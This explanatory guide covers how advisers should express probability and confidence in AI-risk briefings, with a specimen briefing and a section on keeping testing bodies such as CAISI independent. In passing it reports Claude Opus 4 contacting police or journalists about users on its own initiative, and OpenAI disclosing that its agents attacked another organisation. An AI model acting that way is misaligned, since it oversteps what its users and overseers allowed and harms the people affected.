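In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who worked on the board, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

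Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned a probability to each of five expressions, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). They also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and always without an adjective. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted, and he gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt the table.

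A similar misunderstanding affected the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The phrase's author thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

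### The American and British scales

Both governments now have official scales. The British one comes from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
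| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

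An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so an adviser who passes on an ally's assessment should say which scale it uses. The British scale leaves gaps between its bands to keep the terms distinct, but it has no term for an even chance. Kent wanted to ban phrases like "realistic possibility", although this one now has a defined range.

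Neither scale works well for catastrophes. In the earlier risk chain, the yearly chance of disaster could plausibly be anything from 0.008% to 1.8%. If a disaster causes a loss of 10,000, the expected yearly loss is 0.8 at the low end and 180 at the high end, yet a British analyst would call both probabilities a "remote chance". The American scale has no term for anything below 1%. For such risks, the adviser should give the probability as a number, such as "about 1 in 800 a year".

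Words like "likely" can also hide how much the overall probability falls when a judgement has several steps. Suppose a company is likely to release a model (60%) and, if it does, criminals are likely to misuse it (60%). The chance of both is 36%, which is "unlikely" on the American scale.

### Keeping confidence separate

A confidence level describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, with high confidence. They might also give an unfamiliar company a 50% chance of meeting its release date, but with low confidence, because one phone call could change the estimate.

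ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst who writes "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" may leave readers unsure whether "high" describes the chance of an attack or the strength of the evidence. Separate sentences are clearer: "An attack is likely (about 65%). Our confidence is low, because the estimate relies on one informant."

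An assessment can also omit the probability of a judgement altogether. Friedman and colleagues cite the American intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which included the official scale of probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers had to guess how probable each agency thought this was.

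According to the National Intelligence University, analysts struggled to apply the American directive because it did not define its confidence levels, and agencies used them inconsistently. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Few judgements about frontier AI could score well on the last of these. Analysts also state what uncertainty remains and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

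The confidence level is particularly useful to a minister deciding whether to wait for more evidence. If confidence is low because a testing institute had the model for only four days, another week of testing may be worthwhile. If confidence is high and the probability is still 50%, more research probably won't help and the minister may as well decide now.

### Words or numbers

PHIA prefers words because numbers can make a judgement look more precise than its evidence allows. Friedman and colleagues tested whether that precision is real by taking 888,328 forecasts of world events, which 1,832 volunteers had made as percentages, and rounding them to match vaguer ways of speaking. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

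| How the forecasts were rounded | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, best 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven American bands | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three bands, like confidence levels | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two bands, like "we assess that" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The table gives medians. The best forecasters' percentages are large partly because their errors were small to begin with.

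The official American scale therefore loses very little, and letting a confidence level or "we assess" stand in for a probability is a much bigger mistake. But the study assumes that readers take each term to mean the middle of its band, and neither Kennedy nor the State Department had a scale to consult. The best reason to print a number is to prevent readers from misunderstanding the term. An adviser can write "likely (about 65%)" and avoid false precision by using multiples of five, as the volunteers did in about three-quarters of their forecasts.

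The evidence is limited because the average forecast was made 76 days before the question closed, whereas ministers often ask about AI several years from now. The volunteers also gave their forecasts as numbers from the start, so nobody compared them with people who had to use words.

A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief objects that the American scale is cumbersome and that hardly any of the thousands of assessments they handled used it. Much of the best work, they say, happens in a quick call or email. They then write that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, and explain that this means less than 30% of the time. The explanation was needed because that range covers two whole bands of the official scale and part of a third. Advisers can give a number like this even in a quick call, since it takes about a second to say.

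### How accurate analysts are

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. In about 94% of the forecasts, analysts had given more than a 50% chance to an event that happened or less than a 50% chance to one that didn't. The analysts were mostly underconfident, especially on hard or important questions. When they gave an event a 75% chance, a figure closer to 90% would usually have been more accurate.

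*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, found the opposite fault, overconfidence. Statements to which the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better by making every judgement less certain. They were especially prone to false positives, and their biases were much the same whether they expressed uncertainty in words or numbers.

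The two results are compatible because the Canadian forecasts came from written assessments by specialists, while the survey measured officials' intuition. An adviser should probably be wary of a figure offered offhand in conversation, but shouldn't automatically tone down one that specialists have worked on for weeks. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, so the training is worth doing.

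Skill at forecasting wars and elections may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to listen to the companies' technical forecasts, even though the companies have an incentive to excite investors, but they cover only one period of unusually fast progress.

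### When experts forecast different events

Two researchers have given forecasts that seem far apart. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028 at 50%, in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In a November 2026 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, summarised in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 at about 20%.

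If two researchers put the chance of AGI at 50% and 20% but mean different events by it, the average of 35% doesn't estimate the chance of either event. A hurried adviser might still tell the minister that experts put the chance of AGI at 35%.

| Who | What would happen | When | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do | By 2028 | 50% |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
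| Kokotajlo | The same as Erdil's | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

In the interview, Legg expected it to take another three to six years to reach "full AGI", which would match even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories. So one person could consistently accept both Legg's 50% and Erdil's 20%. An AI that can do an ordinary office worker's thinking would matter a great deal to a labour minister, even if it never outperformed the best scientists.

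Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same event. Averaging their figures can be useful in an expected-loss calculation, as it was for the minister whose advisers put the danger at 0.5% and 8%. But advisers should still include both numbers in the briefing and explain whether the difference affects the decision. Both forecasts support a plan that is justified whenever the chance exceeds 10%, but if the threshold is 30%, the minister has to know why the forecasts differ. Patel reports that the two agreed that even the lower figure justified a serious plan, which is more useful to a minister than the average.

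The adviser can also ask each expert what they expect to see soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If such robots exist by the end of 2027 but superintelligence does not, the minister should give more weight to Erdil's forecasts.

Until then, the options should work under either forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than fast progress in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback for slower progress. For example, a ministry could now train staff to respond to AI incidents, which would help in both cases, and put off rewriting a ten-year employment plan until the forecasts are clearer.

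### Two briefings on the same order

Two published briefings on Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary government access to new models, show how much it matters what a briefing includes. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a two-page note for Congress from the Congressional Research Service, and the other briefing is a one-page summary by the House Republican Policy Committee.

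| Subject | Congressional Research Service | House Republican Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and deadlines | Nine tasks with the agencies responsible; eight due dates | Most of the tasks; one deadline |
| Length of early access | 30 days | "Limited" |
| Which models count | Points out that the order doesn't define them | Gives a definition of "frontier AI" from separate guidance |
| Weaknesses | Companies may decline, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review too short | None |
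| Money | New duties have no clear funding | Nothing |
| Choices for Congress | Keep testing voluntary or require it | None |
| Probabilities or a review date | None | None |

The committee's page is a reasonable guide to what the order does. It names groups that might benefit, such as rural hospitals and community banks, and makes clear that the order creates no compulsory licence. A member of Congress could read it in two minutes and answer a constituent's question. But it states that the order "will provide" the government with an early look at powerful models, which is true only if companies volunteer. Its borrowed definition of frontier AI relies on public benchmarks, whereas the order uses a classified one, so a reader could easily misjudge which models qualify.

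The Research Service's note is much more useful to someone drafting a bill. It warns, for instance, that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would create a target for hackers, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new cybersecurity clearinghouse. But it describes the access period as a fixed 30 days, when the order allows up to 30 days. It also mentions the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI but leaves out the ones that Google, Microsoft and xAI had made that spring, which were the best available evidence on whether companies would take part.

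An adviser could turn the note into a decision memo by adding a judgement on that point, such as "The largest developers will probably take part (about 75%), but may hold back their most capable internal models." The 75% is only an illustration. The memo would also need a review date, because the Research Service published its note on 9 July and the framework that would settle many of the note's open questions was due on 1 August.

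### A report without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report* serves readers with very different amounts of time by providing a short executive summary, a longer summary for policymakers and a full report in which sections open with their key information. A minister can read just the executive summary, while an adviser can trace a claim to the research behind it. This works only if each claim and its caveats stay the same in every version. Writers tend to drop caveats first when they shorten a text, so the adviser should check the summary against the full report before quoting it.

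The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content, but 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU had each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Those governments have different laws and interests, so if the report had recommended that they all license frontier models, some would probably have rejected its evidence along with its advice. AI experts also have no special authority on how much economic growth a country should give up for safety.

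The argument against leaving out recommendations is that it leaves the hardest step to the reader. The report describes three paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up dramatically. A government still has to decide which path to plan for and what to do about it. States with few technical staff rely most on the report and are the least able to make these decisions. Readers will also draw policy conclusions anyway. Australia's industry department, for example, notes that the report makes no recommendations, then concludes a few lines later that its uncertain outlook shows a further need for risk management.

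Withholding recommendations makes sense for a report addressed to dozens of governments, but a minister's own adviser has less reason to do so. The adviser knows who is deciding, what the law allows and when the decision is due. If the minister wants a recommendation, the adviser can give one and show which of its assumptions are factual and which are value judgments.

### A specimen page

This briefing continues the earlier example, in which a minister has until 1 March to respond to a release planned for 8 March. **The company, the model, the tests and all the figures are invented.**

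> **To the Minister, 22 February: the release of Heron 2**
>
> **Decision.** You need to decide by 1 March whether to ask Larkfield to change its plan to release Heron 2 to everyone on 8 March. You can't order it to.
>
> **Recommendation.** We recommend asking Larkfield to sell only to vetted customers for the first three months.
>
> **Key judgements.** (1) Heron 2 is highly likely (about 85%) to be able to break into a poorly defended hospital network without human help. Our confidence is moderate, because the tests used a simulated hospital. (2) If everyone can buy it on 8 March, a seriously damaging attack within three months is highly unlikely (10% to 20%). Our confidence is low, because nobody outside Larkfield has tested its safeguards.
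>
> **Evidence.** Heron 2 broke into the simulated hospital in 7 of 10 attempts, with no defenders on duty. Larkfield says that its safeguards stop most misuse. We assume that it will release the version we tested.
>
> **Disagreement.** The police estimate a 10% chance of an attack, because criminal gangs already have tools that work. The cyber agency estimates 20%, because Heron 2 would let less skilled gangs try. Both support the recommendation.
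>
> **Unknown.** Larkfield would not tell us whether it has a more capable internal model, citing commercial reasons.
>
> **Options.**
>
> | Option | Certain cost | Damage if an attack happens | Average loss at 10% | Average loss at 20% |
> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | Do nothing | £0 | £1 billion | £100 million | £200 million |
> | Vetted customers first | £20 million | £250 million | £45 million | £70 million |
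> | Delay three months | £100 million | £0 | £100 million | £100 million |
>
> Selling to vetted customers first is the best option if the chance of an attack is between about 3% and 32%.
>
> **What would change this advice.** If Larkfield refuses, or if testers get past the safeguards within a day, we would recommend asking for a delay. If a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model, we would recommend putting the effort into repairing hospital systems instead.
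>
> **Change since 8 February.** We thought then that the model would need a human guide. The new tests showed that it doesn't.
>
> **Review.** We will review this advice on 5 April, or within a day of any event that would change it.

| Line | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Decision | "Ask but not order" stops the minister from planning around a power that doesn't exist |
| Recommendation | The minister may read no further |
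| Key judgements | The first is about what the model can do and the second about what people will do with it, so new evidence could change one without the other. The numbers matter because a minister might take "highly unlikely" to mean 1% |
| Evidence | It separates a measurement, a company's claim and an assumption, and includes the condition that made the test easier than real life |
| Disagreement | It gives each side's reason, and tells the minister that the dispute doesn't affect this choice |
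| Unknown | Silence would suggest that no such model exists. Larkfield's reason shows that it refused to answer, rather than that it didn't know |
| Options | Doing nothing has a cost too. The range lets a minister who distrusts both estimates see how wrong they would have to be |
| What would change this advice | Each sign leads to a particular action, so officials can prepare for it |
| Change since 8 February | A minister who remembers the earlier note would otherwise wonder which one to believe |
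| Review | Four weeks of sales should show whether the vetting works, with two months of the restriction left in which to tighten it |

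## Checking the advice and keeping it independent

The Heron 2 briefing separates facts from guesses and gives probabilities, but it could still be wrong in ways the minister can't see by reading it. Larkfield, the company selling the model, supplied some of the evidence. The officials who wrote the briefing may have known which answer the minister wanted. If part of the evidence is secret, few people can correct it. The one official who understood the tests may soon leave. Somebody has to look for these problems before the minister acts, and check afterwards whether the advice was right.

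### When companies brief the government

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. A News, a Turkish broadcaster citing Axios, reported that these were among the first briefings the companies had given lawmakers on the cyber threats from their new models. Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the damage it could do, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. The sessions also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

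The staff could hardly have learned as much about those models from anyone else. But a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's capabilities, and both companies stood to gain from action against Chinese copying. Because the sessions were classified, the staff couldn't ask outside experts to check doubtful claims.

Companies can also say too little. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) point out that a developer that looks for risks and discloses them can make its models seem more dangerous than those of a rival that keeps quiet. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when told to use its initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found that other leading models sometimes did the same.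 Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks because this might expose it to liability or regulation.

Staff can check one company against another by meeting them separately and asking both the same questions, including what each would expect its rival to leave out. They can also invite someone from a testing institute to say which claims the institute has reproduced, though a company may be less frank with a tester in the room. Afterwards, they should mark every claim that depends only on the company's word, so that the label stays with the claim when somebody shortens the notes for a committee member.

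Demonstrations need similar care. At another briefing that week, members saw how models with their safeguards removed could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing, and Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary". A demonstration shows that a model can give such help, but not how often the method works or how much the help adds. Members could ask how many earlier attempts failed, and watch someone put the same question to an ordinary search engine.

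### Pressure on CAISI

A government testing centre can check what companies say, but it answers to the government. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted only days as CAISI's director in April 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, reported that the White House had asked Burns to resign, and that some officials blamed the White House's feud with Anthropic. Fall resigned after three months. *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* (Morris) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director. CAISI still had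 no permanent head in November.

In June, a few days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models for the government. According to Hindustan Times, some officials saw the halt in publication as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could also help an attacker, which was a legitimate reason for caution.

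In October, Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

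Critics worry that the White House could politicise findings on hacking and biological weapons, or tone them down to please the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The reply has some force, because findings can't affect the President's decisions if they never reach him. But CAISI's budget had not grown by November, when it was still $10 million a year. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, although outsiders would struggle to detect a change while CAISI isn't publishing.

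An informal arrangement is risky because nobody has written down who may edit a result. It would help to have a short rule that CAISI's technical staff sign their results and the White House decides how to respond to them and what to keep secret. Any request to change a result would go on file with the name of the person who made it. This would cost almost nothing, though a determined official could still apply unrecorded pressure by phone.

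CAISI's mandate creates a further conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it is responsible for evaluating American and foreign models and for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Publishing a finding that an American model was dangerous would make the second job harder.

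### What secrecy costs

CAISI made exceptions to the June halt for two Chinese models. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it, and that month it also released preliminary results on Kimi K3 with AISI. If the exceptions always concern foreign models, the public will hear about the faults in Chinese models but not those in American ones. Advisers without a security clearance would then get a lopsided picture even if every published result were accurate. AISI fills part of the gap, as it did in December with its results on OpenAI's models. A congressional aide may therefore learn more about an American model from AISI, a British institute, than from CAISI.

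Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Outside analysts have rechecked METR's time horizons, for example, but nobody outside government can recheck the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409. An error in it could therefore go unnoticed for years while officials used it to decide which models to examine.

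A published summary of secret work can recover some of this benefit. It could state which version of the model the institute tested, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the success rate and the main conclusion, but leave out the flaws the model found and how it used them. The testers have to spend time writing the summary, and every agency that supplied secret material has to approve it. A careless summary could also show an enemy which defences are weak.

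The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) calls overclassification a persistent problem. It recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence look for ways to share more information at an unclassified level, and consider whether AI could help. Such sharing should be easier for CAISI than for most agencies, because its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations.

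### The House committee's warning about imagination

The same review, published on 31 August 2026, made headlines in September for its warning that AI could cause another "failure of imagination". The phrase comes from the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, applied it to AI in testimony that the committee quotes. He said that before the attacks, the government had failed to take seriously a threat that fitted no existing category, or to connect information scattered across its agencies. With AI, private companies hold the most important information.

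Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report* complained that the committee named no specific measure that would prevent an AI disaster. This is mostly fair. On "black swan" risks, meaning rare and extreme events, the committee recommends that officials consider carefully how to keep AI tools from terrorists and adopt AI faster themselves. But it also repeats more practical advice from the original commission, which wanted to make imagination a bureaucratic routine by having analysts regularly work out how an enemy might attack and list the signs that would come first.

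Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the committee a different account of what went wrong. Hoffman's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* says that the President's daily brief of August 2001, about Osama bin Laden's wish to attack America, followed 35 similar warnings. If so, at least some analysts had imagined an attack and said so repeatedly. More imagination or another warning in the same words wouldn't have helped much. A warning is more likely to have an effect if it specifies a decision, who has to make it and when.

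A third kind of failure occurs when the relevant facts are on record but nobody puts them together. In December 2009, a passenger tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had information about him, but staff hadn't searched all the available databases. OpenAI failed in much the same way before the attack on Hugging Face. An adviser can look for such gaps by asking who else holds records on the subject and whether anyone has searched them.

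The review's most useful lesson for advisers under political pressure comes from the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, in October 2000. For the rest of the Clinton administration, analysts censored themselves and stopped distributing written reports about who was responsible. The commission found that CIA analysts *presumed* the government didn't want such reports, which might leak, hamper the criminal investigation or limit the President's options.

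Advisers to a President who has called the gravest fears about AI a hoax could easily guess that a report supporting those fears would be unwelcome. One protection is a written assessment that answers the same questions on fixed dates, whatever the answers are. Analysts then don't have to decide whether a report would be welcome, and readers notice if one is missing. But some editions will contain little new, and busy readers may stop opening them.

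### Dissent, review and rehearsal

A named dissenter is an official whose job is to argue against the main judgement before it reaches the minister. The dissenter sees all the evidence and gets a signed paragraph in the briefing. The dissenter should concentrate on objections that could change the decision. The Heron 2 recommendation holds for any chance of an attack between about 3% and 32%, so arguing that the chance is 25% rather than 20% would waste the minister's time.

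The dissenter should instead make the best case for a figure outside that range. The chance might exceed 32% if someone has already got past the safeguards on a similar model and shared the method. It might be below 3% if criminals' existing tools can do everything Heron 2 can. If neither case holds up after a few phone calls to check it, the minister has more reason to trust the recommendation.

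Having someone argue against the advice takes several days of a good analyst's time, which is a lot for a team of four. Colleagues may also learn to ignore objections from someone who has been told to object. It's better to give the job to an official who really disagrees, if there is one, and otherwise to rotate it.

An outside reviewer catches errors that the whole team shares. An official in another department might spend an afternoon reading a memo due on Friday. A serious incident needs a stronger body, such as the AI Security Review Board that Egan and colleagues propose. It would be modelled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up after a 2021 executive order. That board reviewed a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had at first published a mistaken explanation, and the board found that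 the company's security culture was inadequate.

That investigation took almost a year, and the board completed only three major ones. Its members worked part-time and couldn't compel companies to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. The proposed board would have full-time members and the power to issue subpoenas, and companies that cooperated would get some protection from legal liability. That protection could make it harder for victims to win compensation, depending on how Congress wrote it. Some members would come from the private sector, so the board would need rules to stop them from judging their own employers or competitors.

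Officials can test whether advice can arrive in time by holding a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through an invented emergency hour by hour. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, held two on AI in 2024. The first included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, with observers from four allied countries. Both shaped a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies can share information about AI security incidents.

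An adviser's office could rehearse the scenario described earlier, in which a model is stolen on a Friday. At 4 p.m. the organiser reads out the developer's report, and an observer times how long the minister waits for a list of usable powers. At 6 p.m. the organiser announces that the only lawyer who knows the export rules is on a long flight. On Saturday morning, in the exercise, the developer refuses to let the government share its test results with hospitals. Each delay reveals a problem the office can fix, such as a missing telephone number or a power that only one person understands.

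If 30 people spend a day on the exercise, it takes the equivalent of six weeks of one person's working time. Companies that take part will also learn where the government is weak. The effort is wasted if nobody fixes the faults it finds, so each one needs an owner and a deadline. Egan and colleagues note that the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantial revision.

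### Scoring dated predictions

Advice on AI can go out of date while officials are still writing it. The Trump administration took 180 days to produce the AI Action Plan that the President ordered in January 2025. According to Egan and colleagues, the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled in that time. Setting a date to review advice helps only if somebody then compares the old judgement with what has happened since, and including dated predictions in the advice makes that comparison hard to avoid.

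Suppose an adviser made three predictions on 1 July 2026. The adviser and the percentages are invented, but the outcomes are real. The last column shows each prediction's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

| Prediction | Chance given | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Chinese model will beat GLM-5.2 on a hacking test by 31 August | 80% | Yes, Kimi K3 did in July | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 |
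| The White House will publish its framework for testing models by 10 September | 60% | No | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |
| A leading developer will disclose by 31 August that its AI agents attacked another organisation | 30% | Yes, OpenAI did on 21 July | (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 |

The adviser's average is 0.89 ÷ 3, or about 0.30, where 0 is a perfect score. That is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by answering 50% every time.

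But three predictions are far too few to judge anyone. Even if all the adviser's percentages had been exactly right, and the events were unrelated, there would have been about a 30% chance of a score of 0.30 or worse. Fifty predictions are much more informative. Suppose an adviser gives each of 50 unrelated events an 80% chance. If that figure is right, the average score will nearly always fall between 0.09 and 0.23. If only 60% of such events happen, the score will average 0.28.

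The individual errors may be more useful than the average error. This adviser expected the government to move faster than it did, and thought a developer was unlikely to admit to an attack by its agents. The second error is a reason to reconsider any judgement about loss of control that relied on the same beliefs.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. An adviser who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming 90% to impress the minister worsens the expected score to 0.25.

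Scoring advisers' forecasts works least well for catastrophes. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another at 2%, and nothing happens, their scores differ by less than 0.001, although the second estimate would justify 20 times as much spending on prevention. An adviser can also build a good record by predicting only easy things, so someone else should choose some of the questions.

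If an adviser predicts an attack and the minister prevents it, the prediction looks wrong. The Heron 2 briefing avoids this by giving the chance of an attack *if* everyone can buy the model on 8 March. If the minister persuades Larkfield to change the plan, nobody scores that prediction.

Keeping score takes perhaps an hour a month and can embarrass advisers. Those who fear for their careers may avoid hard questions, so an office could publish its overall score and keep individual scores private.

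### Two plans for more expertise

These checks need staff. Egan and colleagues estimate that a CAISI employee costs $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave almost nothing for computers or travel. The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a larger plan in August 2026, in a report on AI that automates AI research.

| | CNAS, November 2025 | IFP, August 2026 |
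|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $59.2 million | At least $84 million |
| Staff | 100 | 184 |
| CAISI's role | Lead agency on AI risks across the government | Central hub for AI expertise, within a Commerce Department that leads on frontier AI |
| Route to senior officials | A working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council | A direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official |
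| Information from companies | Voluntary at first, with a plan for compulsory testing and disclosure if that fails | CAISI staff placed inside the companies |

By CNAS's count, AISI was due to receive $88 million for the 2026 financial year. The CNAS budget is about two-thirds of that, and IFP's minimum is only slightly below it. The CNAS plan would spend $34.2 million on staff, $20 million on contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million on compute. It assumes salaries of $190,000, while OpenAI was offering people who test models $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, in November 2025. IFP's total budget is about $457,000 per employee, compared with $592,000 in the CNAS plan, so IFP's larger staff would have less money per person for tests and contractors.

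IFP proposes placing officials inside the companies, where they could see unreleased models and watch how staff handle risks. This would address the weakness of company briefings. But officials who work beside the same engineers for a year may come to share their views, and some will hope for a job at the company. IFP also wants CAISI to sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise compute for their safety teams. CAISI would then be funding companies it also has to test. Short postings and a separate team for the contracts would reduce these risks, with some loss of expertise.

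The direct line would bring the prominence that supporters of CAISI's move towards the White House hope for, but also the exposure to pressure that critics fear. CNAS proposes quarterly reports to Congress, with unclassified versions for the public. These would be a partial safeguard, because an official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to keep it from Congress as well. The protection is limited because the White House would lead the working group that writes the reports.

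A small country can't hire 100 specialists, but it could keep a reserve of outside experts to call up in an emergency. The House Intelligence Committee wants the United States to reconsider a similar reserve made up of former intelligence staff. A dozen academics and former company engineers who hold security clearances and declare their financial interests every year could review an urgent briefing within a day. The government would have to pay for them to practice together regularly, since people who first meet during a crisis will lose hours working out who does what.

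The plans are reasonably compatible, and Congress could combine the access to companies in IFP's plan with the regular reports in CNAS's. But more money alone wouldn't have prevented the June halt. A funding bill could also require CAISI to publish a summary of every assessment within 90 days, or explain to the congressional intelligence committees why it hasn't.
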